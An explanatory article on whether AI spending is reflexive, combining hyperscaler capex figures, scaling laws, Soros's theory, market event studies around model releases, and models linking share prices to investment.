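# Reflexivity in AI spending: how investor expectations and AI progress drive each other

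## What it means to call AI spending reflexive

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on data centers full of specialized chips, and the companies that build and rent them spend more each year. Investors accept the spending because they expect it to be profitable, and they base that expectation partly on what earlier spending produced. Reflexivity is this kind of two-way dependence, in which beliefs about a situation change the situation, which then changes the beliefs. If AI spending is reflexive, its growth depends on investors' beliefs as well as on technology, and anyone who extrapolates the past trend is forecasting both.

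Most of the money passes through Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, five companies called hyperscalers because they own the largest cloud and data-center networks. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, from company filings and forecasts. The total was $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. By June 2026, forecasts for the year came to about $755 billion. The last column below shows the newer guidance that four of the five gave with their results in late October 2026, as collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

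| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in late October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | no figure |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle |

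The October total is lower than the June one only because it leaves out Oracle. Adding the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter allow for Oracle would bring the five firms' total to between $785 billion and $805 billion. Even that is probably low, because Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year alone, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

Other published totals differ mainly in what they count. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $828 billion for 2026, using the top of each company's range and replacing Oracle with SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the 2025 spending of the original five at nearly $500 billion because it includes new finance leases, which are long rental contracts that accountants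 treat much like purchases.

Some of this money is not spent on AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery, and the roughly $150 billion a year that the five firms spent in 2022 and 2023 went largely to ordinary cloud services and corporate investment. AI accounts for more of the increase since then. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five firms' capex equaled 0.6% of US gross domestic product in 2022 and will equal about 2.4% in 2026, compared with a peak of roughly 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. The capex ratio is approximate because it divides worldwide spending by one country's output.

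### Capex, a lab's budget and a training run

Discussions of AI spending often conflate three quantities that differ in size and grow at different rates. Total capex is the largest. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, it grew 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the June forecasts implied a further 98% in 2026. The October guidance is similar, at about double what the four reporting firms spent in 2025. Fitzgerald calculates that those four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier.

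A lab's compute budget is what a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic pays in a year for the computing it uses in research, training and inference (running finished models for users). These two labs rent most of their computing from hyperscalers, which record the payments as revenue. The hyperscalers built the machines with earlier capex, so adding that capex to the labs' compute budgets would count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. OpenAI's data-center capacity had tripled in each of the two previous years, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more work per watt.

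Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half. These estimates are still enough to show that hyperscaler capex is a poor proxy for what goes into the most advanced models.

The cost of one training run, the final computation that produces a model, is the smallest of all. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates it from the depreciated price of the chips for the hours each run used them, plus networking and electricity. The estimate excludes salaries and earlier experiments. Because it includes only a fraction of the chips' working life, a run costs far less than the data center that hosts it. On this measure, the cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1),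 and the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

Epoch AI's more recent *Trends in AI* (2026) reports faster growth. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a run uses, has risen fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold). Compute has grown faster than costs because chips have improved. A dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023, and 3.5 times 1.49 is roughly five. Labs have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025, so the latest part of the trend is based on little data.

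Total capex is roughly doubling, OpenAI's compute budget is roughly tripling, and the cost of a leading training run is growing somewhat faster still. These rates cannot differ indefinitely, because a lab has to pay for its training runs out of its budget and get its chips from the world's supply. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading labs start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of the world's compute. After that, they could keep up their pace only if total capex grew much faster.

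### Why steady progress takes growing budgets

The reason labs want so much more compute each year lies in scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's prediction error to the compute, data and parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that go into its training. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the error of a language model falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05:

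L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the error in predicting the next piece of text and C is the compute. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. Cutting the error by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Halving the original error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the original compute.

Improving at a constant rate therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor every year, and adding the same amount each year brings smaller and smaller gains. At the current fivefold annual growth, the formula implies that error falls by about 8% a year. If a lab kept its training budget level and bought newer chips, its compute would grow by a factor of 1.49 each year and its error would fall by about 2%. So most of the yearly gain from scale depends on someone agreeing to spend more than the year before. Epoch AI likewise attributes most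 of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending and a smaller part to hardware.

Labs have been able to get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the duration of leading runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of all scaling since 2018. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, a limit the trend would reach around 2027. After that, training compute could grow only through more or better chips.

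The exponent of 0.05 is a historical figure, and prediction error is only loosely related to what a model can usefully do. The formula also leaves out some of the ways labs improve their models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though more compute in initial training still helps. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while computing inputs multiplied. This is what one would expect if steady progress requires exponentially growing inputs, but better techniques also contributed, and the index cannot separate their effect from that of more compute.

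A lab that follows the scaling trend has to ask its investors each year for several times more money than the year before, whereas a business with a constant budget only has to persuade its backers once and then avoid disappointing them. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues listed investment alongside power supply as a potential bottleneck, concluding that developers will struggle to raise the capital the trend requires unless investors find the returns convincing.

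### Soros's two functions

The best-known account of reflexivity comes from the hedge-fund manager George Soros. *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) begins with the premise that people never perfectly understand a situation they take part in, which he calls fallibility. Reflexivity is the further claim that their imperfect views influence the situation through their actions. Soros argues that thinking has a cognitive function, in which people try to understand the world, and a manipulative function, in which they try to change it to their advantage. Causation runs from the world to the mind in the first and from the mind to the world in the second.

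Soros explains the relation in words, but it can take the form of two equations, with B for beliefs and S for the situation:

B = f(S) and S = g(B)

Each function takes the other's output as its input. Neither has an independent variable, so the facts no longer provide an outside check on the beliefs. Soros contrasts "It is raining," which is true or false whatever anyone thinks, with "I love you," which affects the person who hears it, whose response may then change the speaker's feelings. In practice the two functions operate one after the other, with each round of events shaping the next round of views. Soros adds that each side influences the other without determining it, which leaves room for surprises from outside.

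In finance, reflexivity means that mispricing shares can change the underlying business. Soros faults behavioral economics for studying mispricing but ignoring this effect. A company with overpriced shares can issue new ones and raise its earnings per share, so the mistaken price temporarily improves the earnings it should reflect. The effect is more direct for an AI lab. If it raises money at a high valuation, it can buy more compute, train a better model and earn revenue it could not have earned at a lower valuation.

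Soros also describes where reflexivity does not apply. The invention of the airplane did not change the laws of aerodynamics, and scaling laws appear to be similar, since investors' enthusiasm does not change the exponent. Enthusiasm does affect C, the compute that labs can afford, and therefore how far along the curve they get by a given year. AI spending is an unusual candidate for reflexivity because the feedback loop between belief and money depends partly on engineering relationships that opinion does not affect.

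In his essay, Soros calls feedback negative when it brings views and facts closer together and positive when it drives them further apart. Rapid growth in spending is not enough to tell which is happening. If AI capital earns what investors expected and they respond by investing more, spending reinforces itself while their views still match the facts. But investors may instead expect AI capital to earn more than it does. The difference is the perceived excess return, and positive feedback in Soros's sense would widen it.

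### Prophecies and bubbles

Soros acknowledges the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", as one of his forerunners. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined it as a false belief about a situation that prompts new behavior, which then makes the belief true. His example is an imaginary solvent bank in 1932 that is ruined when a rumor of its insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their savings. He contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

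A self-fulfilling prophecy starts out false and becomes true, and the process then ends. A reflexive belief may be partly right from the beginning, and it may never come fully true, because the facts keep changing in response to it. Merton's term is hard to apply to the belief that AI models will be far better in two years, which is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if it would have been false without the spending it prompted. Most AI investors hold something closer to a conditional belief, that models will improve if someone pays for the compute. Whether that conditional is correct is an engineering question, but whether anyone pays depends on what people believe.

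Merton also mentioned, in a footnote, the opposite case of a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so that it fails. A forecast of high returns on data centers could be one if it attracted so much capital that competition drove the returns down.

In the ordinary sense, a bubble forms when buyers pay far more for an asset than its future earnings can justify, and it ends when the price collapses. This can happen with hardly any reflexivity. A trading card, for example, can triple in price and then lose its value without the card itself changing. For Soros, a bubble consists of a real trend and a misconception about it, which reinforce each other until the gap between belief and reality becomes too wide to ignore. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of the collateral does not depend on how much credit is available. He regards bubbles as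 only the most dramatic form of reflexivity.

The property case may have a counterpart in AI. Hyperscalers cite demand from AI labs to justify building, and the labs pay for part of that demand with investors' money. Treating the demand as independent of investors' mood would repeat the property lender's mistake. Capital Gains' *George Soros' Theory of Reflexivity*, a newsletter explainer, describes a general mechanism in which technology companies sell to one another, so capital flowing into the industry improves its business results.

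Calling AI spending reflexive is a weaker claim than calling it a bubble. Soros holds that reflexivity cannot exist without fallibility, but the two-way dependence requires only that beliefs affect budgets and that results affect beliefs. Investors could meet both conditions and still be right. *Reflexivity unpacked* argues that Soros largely overlooks how shared narratives and mental models help form bubbles. If investors held many independent views of AI, their errors would tend to cancel out, but when most of them rely on the same narrative about scaling, a single disappointment can change many minds at once.

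### The loop in four steps

For AI spending, the circle of belief and money has four steps:

1. Developers release better models and earn more revenue from them.
2. Investors take this as evidence and raise their estimate of what further AI spending will earn.
3. Share prices rise and lenders offer easier terms, so hyperscalers and labs commit larger budgets.
4. The budgets pay for chips and data centers, on which labs train and run the next models, and the process returns to the first step.

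The second step is Soros's cognitive function and the third is his manipulative function. The fourth is mostly engineering and construction, which is slow. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. All four steps can also run in the other direction. A disappointing generation of models lowers expectations, budgets shrink, and the slower progress that follows seems to confirm that the doubters were right.

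Soros concedes to his critics that there is something obvious about reflexivity, and few people would deny that expectations have some effect on AI budgets. The size of that effect is an open question. It depends on the loop gain, which is the share of an initial change in spending that returns as further spending after one pass through the feedback loop. If the gain were near zero, the loop would still exist but would have little effect on spending.

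One reason to think the gain has risen is that the hyperscalers are running out of their own cash. A company that builds data centers from its profits can ignore a skeptical market for a while. Epoch AI finds that the five firms' cash capex grew about 70% a year between early 2023 and early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew about 23% a year, and that the two trend lines cross around the third quarter of 2026. To stay on trend after that, the companies have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more on capex that quarter than their operations brought in, according to Fitzgerald's figures.

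A rival explanation is that engineering limits set the trend and investors follow. In that case, the trend will change when engineering conditions do, for example when scaling stops yielding better models or when chips and power become scarcer. If investors' beliefs set the trend, a shift in opinion can change it even if chips, power supply and scaling laws stay the same. Wachter and Wachter infer a productivity boom from capex by treating the budgets of profit-seeking firms as evidence of well-founded expectations, so their inference also depends on which explanation is right.

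The last week of October 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the two. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, partly because growth in its search business was slowing, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

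The companies hardly changed their spending plans. Amazon and Alphabet kept their guidance for 2026, Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. The only cut that week therefore had a physical cause, which favors the engineering account. But the companies had announced these plans before Friday's fall, and most of the year's money was already spent, so any response to the market would have to appear in the 2027 budgets. Amazon and Alphabet both said that week that their 2027 budgets would be larger again.

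## How progress in AI changes what investors expect

A better model attracts more money only if investors conclude from it that further spending will be profitable. To conclude that, they need both a technical belief, that more compute will keep producing better models, and a commercial belief, that better models will earn enough for whoever paid for the compute to cover its cost. Scaling laws are evidence only for the technical belief, but companies that need capital have presented the two together.

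### Scaling as a reason to invest

In a short essay published in February 2025, *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman uses AI progress to make a case for continued growth in investment. He first claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the gains are predictable over many orders of magnitude. His second observation is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. His third is that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". From this he concludes that "we see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future."

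The conclusion depends mostly on the third observation. By the first, multiplying resources by ten adds one fixed step of intelligence. If each step also multiplied value by ten, a dollar would earn the same return at every scale. If each step multiplied value by only five, the return on a dollar would halve with every step. With R for resources, I for intelligence and V for value, this is:

I = log₁₀ R and V = 10^(kI) = R^k

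As budgets grow, the return on each dollar stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is greater than 1. Altman's word "super-exponential" means that k increases as models improve. Altman does not measure k in the essay.

Even a high k doesn't guarantee investors a good return, because V is the value to everyone who benefits from AI, and investors receive only what companies can charge for. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold in a year, a lab has to sell ten times as much of it to keep the same revenue, or keep moving to better models. Altman also suggests that AI may resemble the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that few people now think about transistor companies. In that case, the people who financed AI might earn poor returns even though the world benefited.

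By August 2026, Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google's AI lab DeepMind, had publicly described recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better versions of itself) as a key part of the investment thesis, according to Efrati in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. The Next Web reports that Sekhon also admitted that current AI revenue does not sustain the capital expenditure, and warned of a possible "air pocket". On this account, the case for spending depends on what future models will do, because sales of existing ones do not justify it.

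Some investors have acted on the same idea. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes labs and investors as increasingly organizing around the possibility that AI has begun to improve itself. Its examples include Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and Discovery Loop, which has backing and computing power from Google. These deals show that progress has changed what some investors will fund, but those investors are a small, self-selected group, and market prices combine the views of many more people.

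### Bond yields around model releases

The most detailed test with market prices, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), uses US government bonds because share prices can rise either when investors expect higher profits or when they discount the future less. A government bond pays a fixed sum, so its yield mainly reflects how much investors value money at a later date. In standard theory, yields should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, because either expectation gives them less reason to save.

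The 2026 revision of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before the release to 15 days after it, and again with 30 days on each side. They compared the results with those for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

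Yields fell around AI model releases. The average decline exceeded ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. Much of it came before the release, which may reflect leaks, since outside testers often get models early. After a correction for testing many maturities at once, the chance of a movement this large on random dates was about 4% for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. The 13% figure is too high to rule out coincidence. A second test, which shifts the yield data in time and makes no assumption about when labs release models, gave weaker results of 8% and 15%.

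To find out whether good or bad news about AI caused the falls, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. They classed a release as good news if the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of the release, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 good-news releases and showed no significant change around the other 13. Dropping any one release date hardly affects this pattern, but dropping certain combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

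The fall is hard to interpret because the simple prediction was a rise. In the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that new models had led investors to expect less growth, to see less risk of human extinction, or both. The revised paper still calculates that, for this reading to hold, each release would have to have lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, respectively. Andrews and Farboodi call these estimates surprisingly large and now give equal space to explanations in which the news was good.

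One of these explanations, from Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue far more than government spending. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, they calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If investors priced that in fully, yields would fall by about 70 basis points, so a fall of ten basis points would require them to raise their growth forecasts by less than 0.02 percentage points. But the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, and corporate bond yields fell in much the same way as government yields. Both findings count against an explanation specific to the government's finances.

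Other explanations concern who gains from AI. If the profits go mainly to wealthy shareholders, who save much of their income, their demand for safe assets could push yields down even as the economy grows faster. Yields could also fall if the people who hold safe bonds expect AI to reduce their own wages.

A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), gives some support to explanations of this kind. It covers 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points after closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 points after open ones. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both, so faster progress alone cannot easily explain the difference. Investors may instead have been reacting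 to who would profit, since the owners of a closed model can charge for it more easily.

Björkegren's results also weaken part of the original finding, because in this larger sample it made no meaningful difference whether a release brought forecasts of general AI closer. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results hold when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which released open models, so the disagreement depends partly on which releases count as major. Both studies also assume that labs do not time their releases to coincide with other market news.

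Investors therefore seem to respond to AI releases, but these studies do not measure what investors expect AI capital to earn. If each release had set off a large increase in planned investment, demand for funds should have risen and pushed up yields, but yields fell around the releases of closed models.

### Share prices around model releases

Share prices bear more directly on the question, but the evidence from them is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi applied their method to the S&P 500 index and to Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use. Around AI model releases, both mostly moved as they did around random dates, whether the release was good or bad news.

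*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that the companies most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over the five days around releases by leading labs. The study measured exposure by how closely a company's share price moved with weekly growth in AI use, based on records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles roughly 2% of worldwide use. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was only marginally significant. Releases by other labs had a weaker effect.

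This is evidence that progress changes expectations about which companies will gain from AI, but many of those companies don't build data centers. Exposure was highest in retail and lowest in health care and non-durable goods. Borri and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, in which companies whose work was most exposed to AI gained about 5% relative to the least exposed after the launch of ChatGPT. If retailers rather than cloud providers receive most of the profit from better models, share prices can respond strongly to progress without justifying more capex.

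Progress in AI does not always favor the owners of chips. Björkegren notes that Nvidia's shares fell sharply in January 2025 after DeepSeek released its R1 model, because the model raised doubts about how much spending AI needed.

Nvidia showed no clear response in the bond study, but its shareholders may still have cared about progress. Prices move when news differs from what investors expected, so a model that is exactly as good as they expected should leave the price unchanged, however high their expectations were. Borri and colleagues find that the most exposed companies also outperformed in weeks without a major release, by 0.34% a week compared with 0.60% over the whole sample, so much of the change in expectations may happen gradually. Event studies can detect changes in investors' beliefs around a date, but not how optimistic investors were beforehand.

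### Inferring beliefs from spending

Wachter and Wachter address the level of optimism by working backward from capex. Their starting point is that a profit-seeking company keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover its cost. In their model, this condition is:

α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

The left side is the expected marginal return, the amount one more dollar of AI capital is expected to bring in each year. It rises with productivity z and falls as the capital stock K grows. α is capital's share of output, set at one third. On the right, r is the return investors require, 15%, and δ is the rate at which the equipment loses value, 25%. A dollar of AI capital therefore has to bring in 40 cents a year.

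If r and δ stay the same, the equation holds only if K grows in proportion to z. A company that wants 2.7 times as much capital must believe that its capital has become 2.7 times as productive. The required return cancels out of this ratio, so the estimate does not depend on whether 15% is the right figure.

Wachter and Wachter then apply the condition to the five hyperscalers. Capex of $155 billion in 2022, with equipment losing a quarter of its value each year, implies a starting stock of $620 billion. They put total capex for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. That money has to replace the old equipment that wears out in the first year, expand the stock by a factor m, and replace worn-out equipment in the larger stock for three more years:

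2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]

Solving for m gives about 2.7, but applying the same formula to 2024 through 2026 gives only about 2.0. The 2027 figure, $1,090 billion, is the authors' own estimate, and no company had given formal guidance for that year. The formula also overstates replacement spending, and so understates m, because it assumes that companies expanded all at once in 2024. Most of the spending came later and needs less replacement by 2027. Leaving out the replacement term would raise m to about 4.7.

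The effect on the whole economy is much smaller than 2.7-fold, because the AI sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the jump adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. They get their higher figures by also assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Annual AI investment afterward |
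|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Only the 5-point figure follows from observed and projected spending. The paper uses 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty, and cites the wide spread of expert forecasts in support. The range of 5 to 58 points therefore depends partly on spending figures and partly on an assumption about future breakthroughs.

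The method cannot detect exuberance, because it assumes that companies invest rationally. Suppose managers believed in a 2.7-fold jump when the true jump was 1.5-fold. They would build the same data centers, and the calculation would still produce 2.7. But in the model each dollar of capital would then bring in about 27 cents a year instead of 40, for a return of about 2% after depreciation rather than 15%. The 13-point difference is the perceived excess return, which would not show up in the capex data. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their estimate identifies the productivity gain managers believe has occurred, and they name the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s as a case where such beliefs were wrong.

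Rivalry could also inflate the estimate, because in a winner-take-all race each company may invest as if it will win, although only one can. Wachter and Wachter check this by repeating the calculation for each hyperscaler as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jumps range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the result does not depend on companies holding incompatible expectations.

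That check does not cover defensive spending, which is investment to keep existing business. A company that spends $50 billion on AI to protect $20 billion a year of existing profit earns 40 cents a year on each dollar and satisfies the condition without any gain in productivity. Wachter and Wachter mention possible errors in the other direction, from cautious managers, who would invest less than their beliefs justify, and from companies that hold back capacity to preserve a monopoly.

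Enthusiasm for AI could also have made capital cheaper by lowering the required return, which cancels out only if it stays constant. If it fell from 15% to 10%, companies would want 22% more capital at the same productivity, and the implied jump would shrink from 2.7 to about 2.2. Wachter and Wachter argue that the required return has, if anything, risen.

This kind of reasoning carries a further risk when investors use it themselves. When they buy shares because they take large budgets as evidence that AI will be profitable, they make the next budget easier to finance. That budget then supports their belief, even without new information about the technology.

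### Cahn's two probabilities

David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, an essay from the second half of 2025, he argued that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could justify the investments companies were then proposing for the next decade. He thought the probability of reaching AGI implied by total capital spending on data centers was diverging from the probability implied by scientists' reasoning from first principles.

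Cahn's evidence was that progress had tapered off despite much larger training clusters. He described GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, as an incremental advance, and he cited prominent researchers who seemed to be lengthening their timelines for AGI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had spoken of "a decade of agents" rather than AGI in 2027. He suspected that researchers were becoming less certain about how compute turns into capability, and that Wall Street had not fully noticed.

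Unlike Wachter and Wachter, Cahn compared spending with an outside standard, which is an advantage. But he did not give a number for either probability, and he judged scientific opinion from a handful of public remarks. Capex can also rise because customers want more of the AI that already exists. Cahn thought that Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest spenders, were increasingly building for that purpose.

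Cahn also faces a version of what economists call the joint-test problem. Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that when an AI company's shares look too expensive, either the market has mispriced them or the analyst's model has left out something valuable. Similarly, if capex seems justified only if AGI arrives, investors may be too hopeful, or Cahn may have underestimated what AI could earn without it.

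Progress in 2026 has undercut Cahn's premise that models had stopped improving quickly. Epoch AI's capability index kept rising at the same rate, and AI agents moved from demonstrations into everyday use. Requests in which a model calls on outside tools grew from almost nothing in early 2024 to about half of the volume on OpenRouter by April 2026, according to Borri and colleagues. In March 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was about 2028. Cahn's own firm had gone further in January, when Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* (2026) declared that AGI had arrived, with coding agents as the first example. Opinion within the firm was divided, however, and its *AI in 2026* forecasts that hopes for a sudden leap will probably end in disappointment and that AI will transform the economy through slower, harder work.

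Cahn's other claim, that the spending needs something extraordinary to justify it, has held up better. Sekhon's remarks from inside Google in August 2026 amount to much the same argument, with recursive self-improvement in place of AGI. Wachter and Wachter's scenarios also lend it some support. Without another productivity jump, their model implies AI investment of $441 billion a year after 2030, well below the $755 billion forecast for 2026. To keep annual spending at the level they estimate for 2027, productivity would need roughly one more jump of the same size.

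It is unclear whether the gap Cahn described has closed, because spending plans rose along with the models' capabilities. Some of the data centers that companies committed to in 2024 and 2025 were ready in time to train and run the models of 2026, so the optimism Cahn criticized may have led companies to fund the progress that later seemed to justify it.

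## How investors' expectations become computing budgets

Investors' optimism about AI increases spending on chips only when it becomes funding, and how much optimism is needed depends on where the money comes from. A hyperscaler can spend its operating cash flow, the cash its business generates before investment, without outside approval. If it sells bonds or borrows from private-credit funds, the lenders have to believe that it will repay them, but they needn't believe in an AI boom. Buyers of new shares have to believe in future profits, because their return depends on them. Investors in a venture round, a private sale of shares in a young company, have to believe in profits that may be many years away. A supplier that finances its customer has an additional motive, because the money comes back to it as sales.

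### Tobin's q

Economists often describe the link between share prices and investment with Tobin's q, the market value of a company's installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. When q is above 1, investors value a data center the company owns at more than it costs to build, so the company can gain by building another. When q is below 1, they value a new data center at less than it costs.

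Suppose a company has 100 shares and data centers that would cost $100 million to replace, and it wants to sell new shares to build $50 million more. If q is 2, each share sells for $2 million, so the company has to issue 25 new shares and its existing owners keep 80% of it. If q is 1, it has to issue 50 shares and they keep 67%. If q is 0.5, it has to issue 100 and they keep half. The new data centers cost the same in all three cases, but the owners give up less of the company to pay for them when the share price is high.

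Before Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, seven of its suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares at whatever price the offering set. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that they got 313 million shares at the final price of $83, and would have got 351 million at $74, the middle of the original price range. Investors' enthusiasm therefore let Anthropic raise the same money by issuing 38 million fewer shares.

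A company's overall q is an imperfect guide to what it should build, because the share price reflects the average value of everything the company owns, not the value of the next data center. Alphabet's share price, for example, also reflects its very profitable search business.

Economists have also long disagreed about why investment follows share prices. In the traditional view, which *When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) associates with James Tobin, prices reflect what capital will really earn, so managers and shareholders are responding to the same facts. John Maynard Keynes thought that share prices were partly irrational and affected investment by changing the cost of raising money. Only Keynes's account allows a mistaken price to change what companies build, as Soros's theory requires.

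### Which companies follow their share price

Baker, Stein and Wurgler tested Keynes's account by comparing companies that need to sell shares with companies that don't. A company with plenty of cash can ignore an irrationally low share price. In their model, a company that has to sell underpriced shares invests only up to the point where:

f′(K)/(1 + r) = 1 − δ(1 − D)

The left side is the present value, at a discount rate r, of what the last dollar of investment K brings in. On the right, δ is the percentage by which the market misprices the shares, which is negative when they are too cheap, and D is the fraction of a new asset that the company can pay for with debt. If the shares are fairly priced, the last dollar has to bring in a dollar of present value. If they are 20% too cheap and debt covers half of each asset, it has to bring in $1.10. The company would then turn down a project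 worth $1.05 per dollar invested, even though the project is profitable.

In the model, mispricing changes what a company builds only when its shares are underpriced, which can stop good projects. An overvalued company sells as many shares as it can, but it can put the proceeds in the bank, so it builds no more than it otherwise would. Baker and colleagues note that this changes if a company has to do something concrete with the money to justify raising it. AI companies are probably closer to that case, since they sell shares on the promise of building.

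The test used 52,101 annual observations of listed companies from 1980 to 1999. Baker and colleagues sorted the companies into five equal groups by an index of dependence on equity, which rises with a company's debts and falls with its cash flow, cash holdings and dividends. They then measured how closely capex followed q in each group, after allowing for current cash flow.

When q rose by 1, capex rose by 1.2% of assets in the least dependent group and by 3.3% in the most dependent. In the most dependent group, a typical change in q (one standard deviation, or 0.93) moved capex by 3.1% of assets, about half of the 6% that the median company in the whole sample invested each year. A typical change in cash flow moved it by only 1.7% of assets.

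These results don't prove that mispricing matters, because q also contains information about a company's prospects, and dependent companies might respond more to that information. Baker and colleagues therefore replaced q with the return on each company's shares over the following three years, reasoning that overpriced shares tend to do badly later. High investment was followed by poor returns, and the link was stronger in dependent companies, which the rival explanations they considered do not predict. But later returns are a noisy measure of mispricing, so the test is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

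No company in the sample came close to the size of today's hyperscalers. The most responsive companies were young and indebted, with little cash and no dividend. That description fits AI labs much better than Microsoft, and it increasingly fits Oracle.

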